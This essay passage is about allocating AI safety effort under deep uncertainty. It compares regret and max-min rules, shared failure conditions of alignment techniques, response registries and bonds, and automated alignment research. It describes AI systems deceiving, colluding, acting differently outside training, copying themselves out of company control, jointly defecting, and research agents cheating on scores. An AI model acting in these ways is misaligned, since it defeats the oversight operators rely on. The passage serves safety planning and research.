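*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method in which analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, varying the assumptions, and record how each plan performs in each possible future. They then use statistics and graphs to look for patterns in the results. If a plan did badly mainly when false alarms were frequent, for example, they could revise it and run the model again.

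One way to compare plans is by regret, which *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses to rank climate policies. Regret is the difference between the outcome people got and the best one they could have had. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. With the numbers from the worked example and two possible futures, the results are:

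| Plan | Yearly gain if the forecast catches 50% | Yearly gain if it catches 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Forecasting alone | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0.78 |
| Robust design alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Doing both forecasting and robust design is the clear choice if forecasting research costs little. If it costs more than about 0.16 a year, robust design alone has the smaller maximum regret.

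A more cautious rule, max-min, is to pick the plan with the best worst case. Here that is robust design alone, with a worst case of 0.50 against 0.45. Choosing it means giving up a possible 0.37 a year to avoid a possible loss of 0.05. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods used in climate economics, warns that max-min is often too conservative. It also notes that none of the methods for such deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique answer, so someone still has to choose the rule.

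These methods also need a list of possible futures. People don't have to agree on how likely each one is, but a kind of defection that nobody thought to include won't appear in any of the thousands of runs.

Part of the answer is to keep the division adjustable. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, recommend near-term strategies that can often adapt as people learn more. For AI, that might mean funding the cheapest safeguards and a modest forecasting programme now, then moving money based on the results of drills and blind tests. A forecasting team would gain or lose funding depending on how reliably it found planted dispositions.

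### Do the methods fail under the same conditions?

Spreading effort over several methods reduces risk only if the methods don't all fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines whether alignment techniques tend to fail under the same conditions.

In one conceptual analysis, seven safety techniques were checked against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as AI systems colluding or a sudden jump in ability. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one shared almost all their failure conditions. These are also the easiest techniques to add to current systems.

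Two other methods, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering, a form of interpretability, finds patterns in a model's activations and changes them. It might fail to detect deception that a model learned early in training, but a debate could expose it. Two debaters might collude, but this wouldn't affect representation engineering because it doesn't rely on debaters.

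Six of the seven techniques fail if a system learns to behave well in training but acts differently in circumstances that training didn't cover, which is the central problem in Christiano's scenario. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to build it.

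That is a good argument for robust design, even though Dung and Mai treat monitoring and governance as outside their scope. An external switch cuts an agent's network connection no matter how the agent's training generalised. Interpretability is less robust, because Dung and Mai judged representation engineering vulnerable to both early deception and dangerous generalisation. A forecast based on a model's internals could therefore fail in some of the same cases as the training it is meant to check.

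They acknowledge that their judgements are exploratory, and the judgements are not always consistent. One example is iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems. Their summary table lists no problems with deception or collusion for this technique, but they warn of both in the discussion. The totals in the table therefore matter less than the general pattern.

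They also argue that funders should often prioritize a technique with unusual failure conditions over a more reliable one. Suppose an existing safeguard fails in 10% of cases. If a second safeguard fails in only 5% of cases, but the first also fails in all of them, both fail in 5% of cases. If the second instead fails in 20% of cases, independently of the first, both fail in only 2%.

### Who can do which work?

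AI companies are best placed to forecast from models' internals, since they hold the weights, training records and transcripts. Even the outside investigators of the July attack worked at OpenAI's offices, using data it supplied. Dung and Mai think these companies are also well placed to test whether debate can fit into existing training, because they already have the infrastructure.

They have much less reason to pay for fallback capacity in other people's hospitals and power grids. Mengesha describes robustness as a public good that benefits nearly everyone, while the costs fall on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity. Governments could fund it, or require it of the organisations that run essential services. Dung and Mai add that publicly financed projects could pursue techniques that make a system safer but less capable, because these projects face less pressure to keep up with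 rivals.

Mengesha also proposes a registry of responses, which only a public authority could run well. The authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan that sets out what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. Officials could then look for gaps between the plans before an emergency. The scenario library would itself be a forecast of the kinds of failure that could happen, though not of when they would happen.

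Markets could help enforce the plans. Under Mengesha's proposal, companies might post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act when their declared conditions were met. Suppose a halt would cost a company \$50 million and the authority had a 50% chance of catching a failure to halt. The bond would have to exceed \$100 million to make halting the cheaper choice.

Ordinary insurance looks less suited to joint failure. Insurers can cover fires because few customers have one in the same week, but a correlated defection could lead all of them to claim at once. Insurers also have no record of past defections to base prices on. They could still charge less to customers that practised working without AI, since such practice is easy to check and would also limit losses from routine outages.

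### Does automated research change the balance?

If AI agents can do alignment research cheaply, the shortage of researchers may matter less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. The agents had up to 48 hours to read earlier research, propose training methods, and test each one by training a model for about half an hour and checking its score. The score combined three to five tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them.

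For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers also collected ideas on seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

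An agent cost about \$4 an hour in model fees, compared with \$150 an hour for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about \$130, not counting the computers they trained on, and one person working for eight hours would cost \$1,200.

But the researchers had specified all ten failures in advance, and tests for them already existed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without such tests the agents have nothing to improve against. No established test exists, for example, for a disposition to defect together in an emergency. So the easier correction becomes, the more valuable it is to work out what needs correcting, which is a task for forecasters.

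They propose automating some of that as well, with a "rare-misalignment forecaster". Researchers would train a model to predict the failures of one generation of AI systems from what people knew about the previous one, and would check its predictions against past generations. The forecaster could produce a useful list of things to test, but it would have trouble predicting large joint defections because no past generation includes one.

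Agents could also do some of the work on robust design. Chen and colleagues suggest having them look for better ways to monitor AI systems that might be working against their operators, since researchers can score such methods against simulated sabotage. Agents could also try to shorten database restore times or reduce false halts. They can't so easily keep nurses' skills up or settle who has the authority to stop a rival company's model.

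Automation also increases the number of systems that could fail together. Each team in this experiment consisted of copies of one model that read one another's results on a shared forum. On flattery, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score with the forum, and 17.1% when the researchers removed it. Each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that keeping agents apart, one of the simplest defences against a cascade, reduces performance. A monitor also caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts. Most of it was harmless, such as resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

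Bowkis and colleagues worry more about unintended mistakes. If developers train research agents to win human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. Agents built on the same model may also repeat an error across many studies, so that the studies seem to confirm one another. Forecasts of joint failure are especially vulnerable to these errors because they combine many uncertain results and can't be compared with a past event. Work on recovery is easier to check, because a drill shows within a day whether the backups restored and how much work the staff completed. Organisations that use research agents could therefore let them do more of the measurable work on robust design and keep people closely involved in judging the forecasts.
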